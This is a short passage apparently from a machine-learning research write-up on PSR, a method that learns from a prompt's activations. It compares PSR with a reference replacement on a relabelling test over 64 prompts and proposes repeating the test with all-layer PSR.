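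These results don't directly apply to PSR, which learns from the prompt's activations and works best when applied at every layer. The reference replacement, which also acted on many layers, gave the right answer on all 64 prompts for both models. Repeating the relabelling test with all-layer PSR would show whether a closer copy of a prompt's activations adapts to new instructions as the prompt does.
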